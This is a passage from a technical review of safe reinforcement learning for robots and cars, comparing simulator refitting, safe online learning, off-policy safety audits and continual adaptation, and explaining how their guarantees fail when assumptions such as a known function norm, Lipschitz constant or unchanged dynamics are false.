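The same formula gives how much performance engineers can lose by stopping measurement early. If they stop while they still need a margin of 0.3, they lose at most 2 of the 10 units of reward that a run could earn when ζ = 1.5, and up to 5 when ζ = 0.6.

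For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so in the hardest tasks no algorithm can do much better. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same 1/ζ² factor for tasks that use a long-run average instead of a discounted total, under a technical condition on the variance.

Changing the machine or the limit can therefore save data as well as restore feasibility. Raising the limit from 2 to 2.3 increases ζ from 1.5 to 1.8 and cuts the samples by about 31%. Engineers rarely know ζ in advance, but they can estimate it to within a factor of two with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) further samples. In the second row of the table, that is about 180,000 samples, compared with 71 million.

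These bounds assume a *generative model*, a program that returns a random next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses. A simulator can do this, but a real car cannot start at full speed beside an obstacle. The bounds also do not include the harm done while collecting samples.

### Keeping the limit while learning

OptPess-LP, which Tao Liu and colleagues published in 2021, learns from real episodes and keeps every policy it runs within the limit with high probability. It needs a *baseline policy*, a first safe policy whose slack is known. Before each episode it estimates the dynamics from the data so far and changes the estimates in two ways:

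- It raises the estimated reward of actions with little data, so that the policy has a reason to try them.
- It raises their estimated cost too, so that the policy tries them only when it can afford to.

Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, then gives the policy with the highest adjusted reward among those whose adjusted cost is within the limit.

*DOPE* (2021), short for Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, adds optimism about the dynamics. Its algorithm searches all models that fit the data and jointly picks the model and policy that give the highest reward, while still using a pessimistic cost estimate.

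This problem may have no solution at the start, because with little data the added cost is so large that no policy passes under any of the models. Similarly, no policy passes SPiDR's test when the gap is too large. DOPE therefore runs the baseline policy for a fixed number of episodes to collect data until some policy passes.

The number of runs needed before the baseline passes the safety test depends on the slack, which is the gap between the cost limit and the baseline's real cost. Suppose the limit is 2, the baseline's real cost is 0.8, and uncertainty adds 2.4 to its estimated cost after 100 runs. The total is 3.2, so the baseline fails. After 400 runs, uncertainty adds only 1.2, and the baseline just passes. If its real cost were 1.4, uncertainty could add no more than 0.6, which would take 1,600 runs.

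Like SOOPER, both algorithms have a bound on regret, the total reward lost while learning. Leaving out logarithms and powers of the episode length, the main term after K episodes is

OptPess-LP: √(S³AK)/slack of the baseline

DOPE: S√(AK)/slack of the baseline.

With 100 states, DOPE's bound is ten times smaller. The slack appears in the bound for the same reason as in the mixture argument above. The larger the remaining uncertainty is relative to the slack, the more often a policy has to behave like the baseline. Uncertainty in episode k shrinks roughly as 1/√k, which adds up to about 2√K over K episodes. Halving the slack doubles the total regret, so the system needs four times as many episodes to bring the average regret per episode back to its old level.

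Under these bounds, a baseline with more slack is therefore better for learning, even if it earns no reward. A parked car with a cost of 0 has a slack of 2, while a slow driver with a cost of 1.5 has a slack of only 0.5, which makes the bound on the number of episodes 16 times higher. Safe learning that expands from one policy to similar ones can get stuck at the parked car, but OptPess-LP and DOPE are not limited to policies that resemble the baseline.

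How much does safety during learning add to the number of samples? Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, give the best known rate for methods that estimate the dynamics as

S²A/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ξ²),

where ξ is the slack of a known safe policy. Compared with the strict bound of Vaswani and colleagues, this has an extra factor of S/(1 − γ), or 1,000 in the small task above, if ξ equals ζ. That does not prove that safety is a thousand times more expensive, because a better algorithm might lower the figure. ActSafe's bound also grows as 1/ε², but it covers continuous states and has a much larger dependence on the length of an episode.

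Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, present an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from real runs, without a simulator or an estimate of the dynamics. Its sample bound therefore does not depend on the number of states, but it grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the acceptable error. Halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 64, compared with 4 for methods that learn a model.

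### What simulator training can save

Researchers have long tried to prove that simulators reduce the need for real data. *PAC Reinforcement Learning without Real-World Feedback* (Zhong, Deshmukh and Scott, 2019) describes two earlier results. One, from 2015, assumes a series of simulators that become more accurate and take more resources to run, ending with the real system. The other, from 2018, assumes a single simulator that is wrong in only a small fraction of states. Both use rewards measured on the real system.

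Zhong and colleagues studied the case where the real system gives no reward signal. A program trains in many simulators, then collects unlabelled observations from the real system, such as camera images, to work out which simulators it resembles. They prove that this takes fewer real samples than the known methods that learn such tasks directly. But they set no cost limit, and they assume that actions have the same effects in every simulator and on the real system, and only the observations and rewards differ. The result therefore does not apply to a car whose tyres behave differently from the simulated ones.

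The 2026 paper of Ni and Kamgarpour deals with both differences in dynamics and a cost limit. The real system is a random draw from the same distribution as the simulators. In training, the algorithm samples many simulators and discards near duplicates. It learns a near-optimal policy for each of the rest, plus one policy that keeps the limit in all of them. On the real system it then works as follows:

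1. It selects the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward.
2. Before each run, it draws at random whether to use this candidate or the safe policy. At first it always uses the safe policy.
3. It compares the average reward and cost of the real runs with the predictions for this mixture. If the difference is too large to be chance, it discards the candidate and selects the next one.
4. If the predictions hold, it uses the candidate more often.

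With high probability, every mixture keeps the limit, and the number of real samples needed is at most about

C/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ξ²).

Here ξ is the slack that the safe policy has in every simulator, and C is the number of simulators needed so that nearly every possible real system closely resembles one of them. C takes the place of the S²A that appears in the bound for learning without a simulator. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound, so the bound still depends on ξ even with a simulator.

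In the small task, S²A/(1 − γ) is 400,000, so simulator training lowers the bound on real samples if C is below 400,000. If covering the range of each unknown parameter takes 100 values, then C is 100 with one unknown parameter, and the bound is 4,000 times lower. With two, C is 10,000 and the bound is 40 times lower. With three, C is a million and simulator training no longer lowers the bound. Ni and Kamgarpour also note that simulator training offers little benefit when many parameters vary evenly over wide ranges.

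It is worth measuring the system before learning on it, because narrower parameter ranges lower the bound on real samples. When two parameters vary evenly, halving the range of each divides both C and the bound by about four. Bench tests that narrow the ranges of friction and motor strength could therefore save more real data than they use, even if the corrected simulator still produces no useful policy.

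Low slack increases the number of real samples needed in two ways here. The number grows with 1/ξ², and the simulators also have to match the real system more closely, to within about ξε(1 − γ)³. In the small task with ξ = 1.5, this tolerance is a difference in probabilities of 0.00075. Halving the slack halves the tolerance, which multiplies C by four if two parameters vary evenly. Together with the fourfold increase from 1/ξ², this requires 16 times as many real samples.

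The theorem has a serious limitation for engineers who have no safe policy, because it assumes that a single policy stays within the limit, with slack, in every simulator. It shows what it takes to improve on such a policy, but not what it takes to find one.

Its definition of safety is also weak for some machines. If γ = 0.9 and the safe policy has a slack of 1.5, the first mixture may use the untested candidate in up to about 7% of runs. The cost averaged over the random choice of policy is within the limit, but in those runs a policy that might crash has full control. Murali and colleagues object that meeting a limit only in expectation is not enough when a single violation can cause damage. For such machines, engineers would need a separate limit on each run or a fallback policy that can interrupt the candidate.

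A simulator may also reduce the real data needed if it is used to train policies that explore. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) notes that learning to explore is often easier than learning the task, and shows that exploratory policies can transfer, under certain conditions, even when the task policy does not. For example, a policy trained in simulation to push a block to a target may fail on a real robot because the simulated friction is wrong. Policies trained only to touch and move the block in varied ways may still work, and the robot can learn the task from the data they collect. With a cost limit, engineers would still have to show that the exploratory policies are safe.

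### When new data are worth collecting

More real data does not always improve a policy. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, studied an operator who runs many similar units, such as shops or vending machines, with a policy from a simulator fitted to past data. Demand may since have changed. The operator can

- keep the simulator as it is,
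- refit it with data from the current policy, which they call *passive adaptation*,
- explore by trying other actions on any unit, for as long as the system runs, or
- run an experiment, which tries other actions at random on a sample of units for a fixed period.

If the system has not changed since the simulator was fitted, provably no strategy improves on the existing policy, so trying other actions can only lose money. If it has changed, data collected under the current policy may not show the change. For example, if a shop always orders 20 units and sells out, its sales records don't show whether it could have sold 30.

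The loss from missing such a change can grow with the square of the time. If the better order gains another 0.01 in value each week while the shop keeps its old one, the total loss is about 0.5 after 10 weeks and 2 after 20. Parikh and colleagues prove that both the unchanged simulator and passive adaptation can lead to losses that grow this way.

In tests on a simulated fleet of vending machines, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent when unsold stock cost little. When unsold stock cost a lot and demand had shifted at only a few machines, passive adaptation did best in cases where the shift had changed which order was best. Once the shift reached many machines, experiments did best in most cases, although one exploring strategy did better when demand shifted most slowly.

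An experiment puts only some units at risk and has an end date, whereas exploration has no such limits and its losses can bankrupt the operator. Engineers with a fleet of robots can likewise test an unfamiliar movement on two robots for a week and leave the others on the old policy. But Parikh and colleagues calculate the budget for losses with the refitted simulator, so an error in the simulator can make an experiment's losses look smaller than they are. A safety limit would need evidence about the actual losses.

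### What the experiments used and achieved

*Physical AI* recommends that studies of sim-to-real transfer report how much real data they use for adaptation. A gain in performance is hard to judge without that figure. In one example from the survey, researchers trained policies on both real demonstrations and simulated data, and average success on six real tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid rose from 45% to 83%.

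SPiDR, which As and colleagues designed to train without real data, is no longer an option when no policy passes. The table compares the remaining remedies. As a rough measure of effort, it also lists what engineers had to provide. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method and test | Real data, or its simulated stand-in | Violations during collection | What engineers had to provide | Final performance | Reuse |
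|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter fitting with informative movements, real Go2 | — | No cost limit | A simulator and a walking policy | Task errors 27–63% lower than with the uncorrected simulator | One fit served four tasks |
| Learned action correction, real G1 | 100 recorded movements | No cost limit, but two robots broke | A simulator, first policies and motion capture | Position errors 18% and 30% lower on two movements | Worked for one movement outside the data |
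| ActSafe, simulated robot with camera | 5,000 runs | 200 runs without a safety penalty, then far fewer violations than three other methods | Warm-up data and a tuned penalty | Slightly less reward than the best of the others | — |
| SOOPER, real race car | — | Average cost within the limit | A fallback policy | About twice the fallback's reward | — |
| Dejavu, simulated HalfCheetahVelocity | 256 runs for the first policy, then up to 1,024 per test | Within its lifetime guarantee | A safe policy that acts partly at random, and a simulator | Highest reward of the safe methods | — |

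The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and measures differ. Improving the simulator can take little real data, but the two experiments in the table that did so did not have to stay within a cost limit while collecting it, and the damage to the G1 robots suggests that collecting the data can be expensive. ActSafe needed thousands of runs, though it learned from images and had no simulator to start from. SOOPER is the only one of the five that improved a policy on a real machine while staying within a cost limit.

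Tangri and Calliess allowed Dejavu 10 million steps on the stand-in for the real system in HalfCheetahVelocity. At 50 steps a second, a robot would need almost 56 hours of continuous running. A single test of 1,024 runs, at 1,000 steps each, would take up to 5.7 hours. This much running time may be acceptable for a machine that is working anyway, since the recordings come from its current policy. It is harder to justify for a robot that someone has to reset after every run. Training the candidate for each test also took about 4.1 million simulated steps, but these need no time on the real machine.

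Reusing a simulator across tasks can change which remedy needs the fewest real runs. Suppose that fitting the simulator takes 100 real runs and that the policy trained in it for each task needs another 15 to confirm that it is safe, while online learning takes 40 runs per task. For one task, the simulator needs 115 runs and online learning 40. For four tasks, both need 160, and for more than four the simulator needs fewer. The break-even point comes later if every new task involves physics that the earlier measurements did not cover.

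### How to compare the remedies fairly

No experiment in the table compares improving the simulator with safe online learning on the same machine and with the same number of real runs. Yu and Liu came closer when they compared further training on real data alone with training in a corrected simulator, using a wheeled robot with a broken axle. But the real-data method was not a safe learning method, and the test had no cost limit. In a simulated grid world, Ni and Kamgarpour found that their combined method learned more efficiently than two safe methods that had no simulator training. They did not test a method that uses its real data to improve the simulator.

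A direct comparison could use the race car, beginning with a simulator in which no policy passes the pessimistic test and one slow policy that supervised trials have shown to be safe. Three groups of engineers would each get 200 real runs. One would use them to refit the simulator, another to learn online starting from the slow policy, and the third would divide them between the two. Every real run should count towards the 200, including those spent tuning a penalty or checking a finished policy. Otherwise a method could seem to need fewer runs and perform better than it does because its most dangerous runs were left out.

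After 50, 100 and 200 runs, the engineers should record the reward, the average cost, the worst single run and their own working hours. They should then give each group a second task and only 50 more runs, to measure how much the work on the first task helps with the second.

A method must succeed 59 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that it breaks the limit in fewer than 5% of attempts. Few laboratories could repeat a 200-run experiment that often on a real car, but they could do most of the repetitions in a second, more detailed simulator and a few on the car. Running everything at two limits, one with half as much slack as the other, would also test whether the tighter limit requires four times as much data in a realistic task, as theory predicts for the hardest finite tasks.

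## What happens when the assumptions behind a guarantee are false

If a guarantee's conditions do not hold on the real system, the real runs used to obtain it are wasted. Pessimistic simulator training needs a penalty at least as large as the simulator's error. Safe online learning needs correct limits on how fast the cost or the dynamics can change. Dejavu needs recordings that represent the conditions in which the new policy will run. When a condition is false, the policy may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so.

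### An error that every simulator shares

Suppose a car drives at 2 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its policy brakes fully when the obstacle is 0.6 metres away. The engineer is unsure how strong the brakes are, so training uses simulators with decelerations of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 m/s². The brakes act at once in all of them. The real car decelerates at 4 m/s², in the middle of the range, but its brakes start to act only 0.1 seconds after the command.

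| Car | Speed 0.1 s after the command | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with weak brakes | 1.65 m/s | 0.57 m |
| Simulator with medium brakes | 1.60 m/s | 0.50 m |
| Simulator with strong brakes | 1.55 m/s | 0.44 m |
| Real car | 2.00 m/s | 0.70 m |

The car stops in time in every simulator, but the real car reaches the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. The simulated speeds are within 0.1 m/s of one another, but each is off by at least 0.35 m/s. Adding more simulators of the same kind would not help, because they would also leave out the delay.

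A large enough penalty weight λ in SPiDR could compensate for the delay, but the simulations don't show how large it has to be. Better measurements can make the problem worse. If the engineer measures the brakes exactly and sets every simulator to 4 m/s², the disagreement between simulators is zero, so the penalty is zero for any λ and the car still hits the obstacle.

The problem is easy to fix once somebody suspects a delay. If half the simulators include the delay, the variance of the predicted speeds rises roughly twentyfold, and the penalty then applies to late braking. A slow test on an empty floor would also reveal the delay, because the car would keep its speed for a tenth of a second after the command.

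### What SPiDR's success with unmodelled effects shows

SPiDR nevertheless stayed within the limit in the simulated race-car test, where the training simulator had no tyre forces or detailed motor model. So penalising disagreement about the included parameters can also protect against omitted physics. A plausible reason is that the simulators' predictions differ most in the situations where the omitted physics matters most. For example, changing the motor strength affects predictions most under hard acceleration, which is also when tyres slip, so the penalty discourages slipping too.

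The test does not show that the two will coincide elsewhere. It involved only one pair of simulators, with the more detailed one serving as the "real" car. In the braking example the overlap is poor, because the simulators nearly agree when the delay matters. According to As and colleagues, disagreement is a proxy that works especially well when the real system is close to the simulated ones.

The PointGoal benchmark of Tangri and Calliess contains nearly the same error as the braking example. On their stand-in for the real system, every command takes effect one step late. SPiDR's training simulators varied only the strength of the motors, so none included the delay. SPiDR still stayed within the limit with the largest of the four penalty weights that Tangri and Calliess tried. But they chose that weight using the "real" system, so the result shows that some weight can cover an error shared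 by all the simulators, not that an engineer could find that weight in simulation.

Dejavu's test has no difficulty with a constant delay, because the current policy's recordings already include its effects.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

Online learning collects data from the real system, so a delay missing from the simulator will eventually appear in them. Its guarantees depend instead on how far a program can generalise from those data to settings nobody has tried.

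SafeOpt's safety proof depends on the multiplier that sets the width of its confidence intervals. In the usual theory,

multiplier = function norm + a term for measurement noise.

The *function norm*, in full the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, measures how large a function is and how rapidly it changes, relative to the smoothness that the Gaussian process assumes. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the intervals remain valid with high probability even if an adversary chooses the unknown function, as long as its norm is below the assumed bound. Safety then depends on that bound being correct.

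In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Christian Fiedler, Johanna Menn and colleagues examined how researchers choose the multiplier. As far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical value with a rule of thumb. Work on tuning quadrotor controllers used a multiplier of 2, and GoSafe, which searched for controllers on the real pendulum, used 3. The methods worked in the reported experiments, but the proofs do not cover them with these multipliers.

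A smaller multiplier than the guarantee requires is tempting because it lets more settings pass. Suppose the predicted cost of a setting is 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the limit is 2. With a multiplier of 2, the upper end of the interval is 1.7 and the setting passes. If the function norm is 10, the multiplier must be at least 10, so the upper end is at least 2.5 and the setting fails.

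Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals alone. They generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With a multiplier of 2, the true function fell outside the intervals at one or more points in 27% of the data sets, averaged across functions, though the rate varied widely between functions. The measurements covered only a quarter of the range they checked, so many of these failures may lie far from any data.

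They then ran the complete algorithms 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 tests per run. Where the theory applied, the permitted chance of a violation was 1%. Final performance is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold that the algorithm achieved.

| Basis for calling a setting safe | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
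|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz constant and noise bound | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, but with the norm set too low, the violation rate on the worst function was more than 13 times the 1% target. The average rate was 0.9%, but an engineer with one machine cannot tell beforehand whether it resembles the average function or the worst.

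Overestimating the norm is safe but can prevent learning altogether. Even with the correct norm, almost a third of runs never began to explore. Engineers have little to help them avoid both overestimating and underestimating the norm, because nobody knows how to turn ordinary knowledge of a machine into a numerical bound on it. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that, as long as safety depends on such a bound, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice.

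The Gaussian process's other settings matter too. When Fiedler and colleagues set it to assume that the function varied four times more slowly than it did, SafeOpt again broke the limit. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of runs on the worst function. These figures conflict, because the average across functions cannot exceed the rate for the worst one, so the size of the effect is unclear.

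### Replacing the norm with a Lipschitz constant

The last row of the table is their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to test next. To decide what is safe, it uses a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the measurement error. Written for a cost limit d, the rule is

measured cost + E + L × distance to the new setting ≤ d.

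If a car at speed 1 has a measured cost of 0.5, with L = 1, E = 0.1 and a limit of 2, LoSBO certifies speeds up to 2.4 as safe. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability. A badly chosen Gaussian process can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so engineers can adjust it while the machine runs.

LoSBO also performed best in the experiments. It could use the narrow intervals from a multiplier of 2 to guide its search because it did not rely on them to determine what was safe. However, no one has proved that LoSBO always explores well enough to find a good setting.

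The guarantee can now fail if L is set too low. If the true value in the speed example is 2 and the engineer assumes 1, the cost at speed 2.4 could be 0.5 + 2 × 1.4 = 3.3. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can interpret a limit on the rate of change much more easily than a function norm. But in their experiments they calculated L from the artificial function and added 10%, which nobody can do for a real machine. They also warn that estimating L from data doesn't solve the problem when safety requirements are strict, because the measurements used for the estimate would already have to be safe.

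*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. Its algorithm returns to the norm but deliberately overestimates it from the data. The overestimate is necessary because a fitted function tends to have a lower norm than the true one, and it becomes tighter as data accumulate. The paper includes a safety proof for the whole algorithm. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data, but does so locally, so that it can explore less cautiously where the function is smooth.

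These estimates improve on an unsupported number because they change with the evidence, but they still require the safe data to be informative about places not yet tried. A car's cost may rise gently with speed until the tyres lose grip and then rise steeply, and measurements taken below that speed may show no sign of the change.

ActSafe and SOOPER face the same difficulty with learned dynamics. If their intervals are too narrow, the set of plausible models may exclude the real system, and the "worst-case" cost may be too low. Engineers can check a model's *calibration*, which is how well the share of its intervals that contain the true value matches the intended share. Of 1,000 predictions with 95% intervals, about 50 should miss. If 120 miss, the intervals are too narrow. But this check covers only states the machine has already visited, and a safe learner relies most on its intervals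 just outside those states.

### What Dejavu's audit can detect

Dejavu avoids these constants by testing each policy on recorded costs, and its own conditions are about the recordings. As a built-in check, the average of the capped weights, called the retained mass, should equal 1.

| Condition | What goes wrong if it is false | Visible in the retained mass? | Another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap on the weights never applies | The cost estimate may be too low | Yes | None needed |
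| The current policy sometimes takes every action the candidate may take | The estimate leaves out the missing actions | Yes | Compare the two policies' action probabilities |
| The runs are independent | The test counts similar evidence many times | No | Record on different days and machines |
| The dynamics stay the same | The approval applies to a system that no longer exists | No | Track prediction errors over time |
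| Nobody used the current recordings to train or choose the candidate | A candidate may pass because it fits those recordings | No | Freeze the candidate and log who used the data |
| No step costs more than the stated maximum | The betting calculation is invalid | No | Check the recorded costs |

The retained mass reveals missing actions because their weight never enters the average. If the current policy always brakes and the candidate would brake only half the time, every recorded action has a weight of 0.5. The retained mass is therefore 0.5, and the engineer knows that half of the candidate's behaviour is missing from the data.

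The retained mass cannot reveal a change in the dynamics because it depends only on action probabilities. In the earlier example of braking and swerving, the weights were 0.625 and 2.5, and their average was 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. That average is the same whether the floor is dry or wet, and whether the cost of swerving is 3 or 300. A retained mass of 1 on data recorded on a dry floor is therefore no evidence that the candidate will be safe on a wet one.

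The test can be just as misleading when the runs are dependent. Suppose a warehouse floor is dusty on half of all days. The candidate has a cost of 5 on dusty days and 0.2 on clean ones, for an average of 2.6, above the limit of 2. If the engineer records 20 runs on 20 randomly chosen days, the chance of seeing no dust is about one in a million. If all 20 runs come from one day, the chance is one in two, and recording 2,000 runs that day would not reduce it.

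Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems operate continuously, without separate runs, and change over time. They leave extending the lifetime guarantee to such systems for future work.

### When the system changes

In the earlier friction example, the car needed a friction coefficient of at least 0.49 to take the bend at 2.2 metres per second. A policy that takes the bend safely at that speed on new tyres will skid once wear reduces the coefficient to 0.45. An extra load can also make a policy less safe without changing the car's path. A 3 kg car carrying 1 kg has a third more kinetic energy in a crash than it would unloaded at the same speed.

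Such changes affect every remedy. A simulator fitted when the tyres were new becomes too optimistic, and if its posterior is narrow, it also understates the uncertainty. ActSafe keeps policies in its safe set that are no longer safe. In SOOPER, the fallback policy may have become unsafe, so handing control to it no longer guarantees safety. Engineers can give approvals an expiry date and give old data less weight, but then they have to collect new evidence regularly.

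Another response is to keep adapting the policy after deployment. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method, SCDA, for doing this. The policy first trains in simulation under wide randomization with a cost limit. It then continues training on the real robot with a stricter limit and a penalty for changing the parts of the policy that mattered most in simulation.

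When cost is well above the limit, training only reduces it, and when cost is well below the limit, training only increases reward. Near the limit, training does both, and if the two goals conflict, it removes the part of each goal's update that would work against the other goal.

The penalty addresses *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. It comes from a technique called elastic weight consolidation and equals

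λ/2 × the sum over the network's parameters of F × (new value − old value)².

λ is a strength that the engineer chooses. F is the Fisher information of a parameter, which here measures how strongly the policy's actions in simulation depend on it. Important parameters become expensive to change, while the others remain free to adapt.

### The robot-arm experiments

Josifovski and colleagues tested SCDA on a KUKA robot arm and in a simulation adjusted to match it. The policy had to move two joints to reach one of four targets without turning either joint past a safety limit. It was first trained on all four targets in the randomized simulation, then adapted to one target at a time, with 100 runs on each. The researchers compared versions with and without the cost limit, and with and without the penalty on forgetting, using five seeds each.

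| Adaptation method | Safety during adaptation | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Overshot targets and hit the joint limits, without recovering | Slightly higher reward on the current target |
| Reward with the forgetting penalty | Same | Same |
| Reward and cost limit | Average cost reached the stricter limit | Adapted fastest, but did worse on the other targets |
| Reward, cost limit and forgetting penalty (SCDA) | Average cost reached the stricter limit | Adapted more slowly but kept its skill on the other targets |

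When Josifovski and colleagues summed reward and cost over all four targets, only SCDA improved on the unadapted policy. It achieved part of its safety by slowing down near targets or staying away from one close to a joint limit, which reduced the reward.

In a harder task, the arm had to position a gripper around a box without hitting the stand. After 100 runs of adaptation, successful grasps on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average collision cost per step fell from 0.1 to 0.0. These results also come from five seeds, so the percentages may be based on very few grasps.

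The second row of the table shows that preventing forgetting does not by itself preserve safety. The policy in that row had learned to stay within a cost limit in simulation and was penalized for departing from what it had learned, but it still became unsafe once it was trained only for reward.

This may be because F, in the penalty formula, measures how much a parameter affects the policy's actions, not how much harm a change would cause. F is also averaged over simulated experience. If a parameter strongly affects the actions in every situation, its F might be 4. If another parameter has the same effect but only in emergencies, which make up 1% of the experience, its F is about 0.04. The penalty for changing the emergency response is then a hundred times smaller than the penalty for the same change to ordinary driving, although the emergency response may matter more for safety.

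SCDA is not yet a solution to wear or new loads. The experiments tested only the move from simulation to the real arm and changes of target. Josifovski and colleagues assume that any later change stays within the ranges randomized in simulation, and they say their method cannot automatically detect changes outside those ranges. The adaptation runs also have no safety guarantee like ActSafe's. The unadapted policy hit the joint limits for some targets, which was acceptable because the program ended the run there. On a machine where crossing the limit causes damage, the first adaptation runs would need a fallback or another safeguard.

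### When each failure becomes visible

How dangerous a false assumption is depends partly on when somebody can notice it:

| Failure | Earliest warning | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A delay missing from every simulator | Before deployment, in slow test runs | The time between command and response, and errors on recordings not used for fitting |
| Missing actions or capped weights in Dejavu | Before deployment | The retained mass |
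| A Lipschitz constant that is too low | During learning, if the cost already rises too steeply inside the safe set | The rate of change between tested settings |
| Gradual wear | During operation, if the policy's movements depend on the worn part | The model's average prediction error over time |
| A sudden change, such as a dropped load | During a run | Sensors that can trigger a fallback |
| Recordings that miss some conditions | Often only after harm | Costs grouped by day, machine, load and surface |
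| A rise in rare, severe harm | Usually only after harm | Near misses as well as the cost itself |

Measurements can show early on that an assumed Lipschitz constant is too low. If the measured cost is 1.0 at speed 2.0 and 1.3 at speed 2.2, it rises by 1.5 per unit of speed. An assumed constant of 1 is then wrong, unless measurement error explains the difference, and the engineer should stop expanding the safe set even though no run has broken the limit. Measurements inside the safe set won't reveal the error if the function changes slowly there and steeply just outside.

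Wear can be easy to detect if the machine uses the worn part. Suppose a model's prediction of a car's position is normally off by 2 cm in a random direction at each step, and worn tyres add a steady 1 cm. If the steps are independent, averaging over 100 of them shrinks the random error to about 0.2 cm, so at 50 steps a second the extra 1 cm is easy to detect after two seconds. But a car that has only been driven slowly may show no extra error, and then skid the first time it has to turn quickly.

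The average cost can take many runs to reveal a problem. If the limit is 2, the real average is 2.6 and the cost of single runs has a standard deviation of 3, the excess reaches twice the standard error after about 100 runs. By then the machine has caused 60 units of cost more than the limit allowed. Near misses can reveal a problem earlier. If a car normally clears an obstacle by 40 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a drop in the average to 35 cm reaches twice the standard error after 16 runs, perhaps without a collision.

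For failures that appear only during a run, a fallback policy has to act before the harm occurs, and it must not depend on the assumption that has failed. A program that computes the braking point from the simulators in the first example would accept 0.6 metres, because the car stops within that distance in all of them. The real car needs 0.7 metres, even when the fallback policy brakes. Engineers should therefore set the trigger from stopping distances measured on the real car, repeat those measurements as the brakes and tyres wear, and add the distance the car travels while the monitor reacts.
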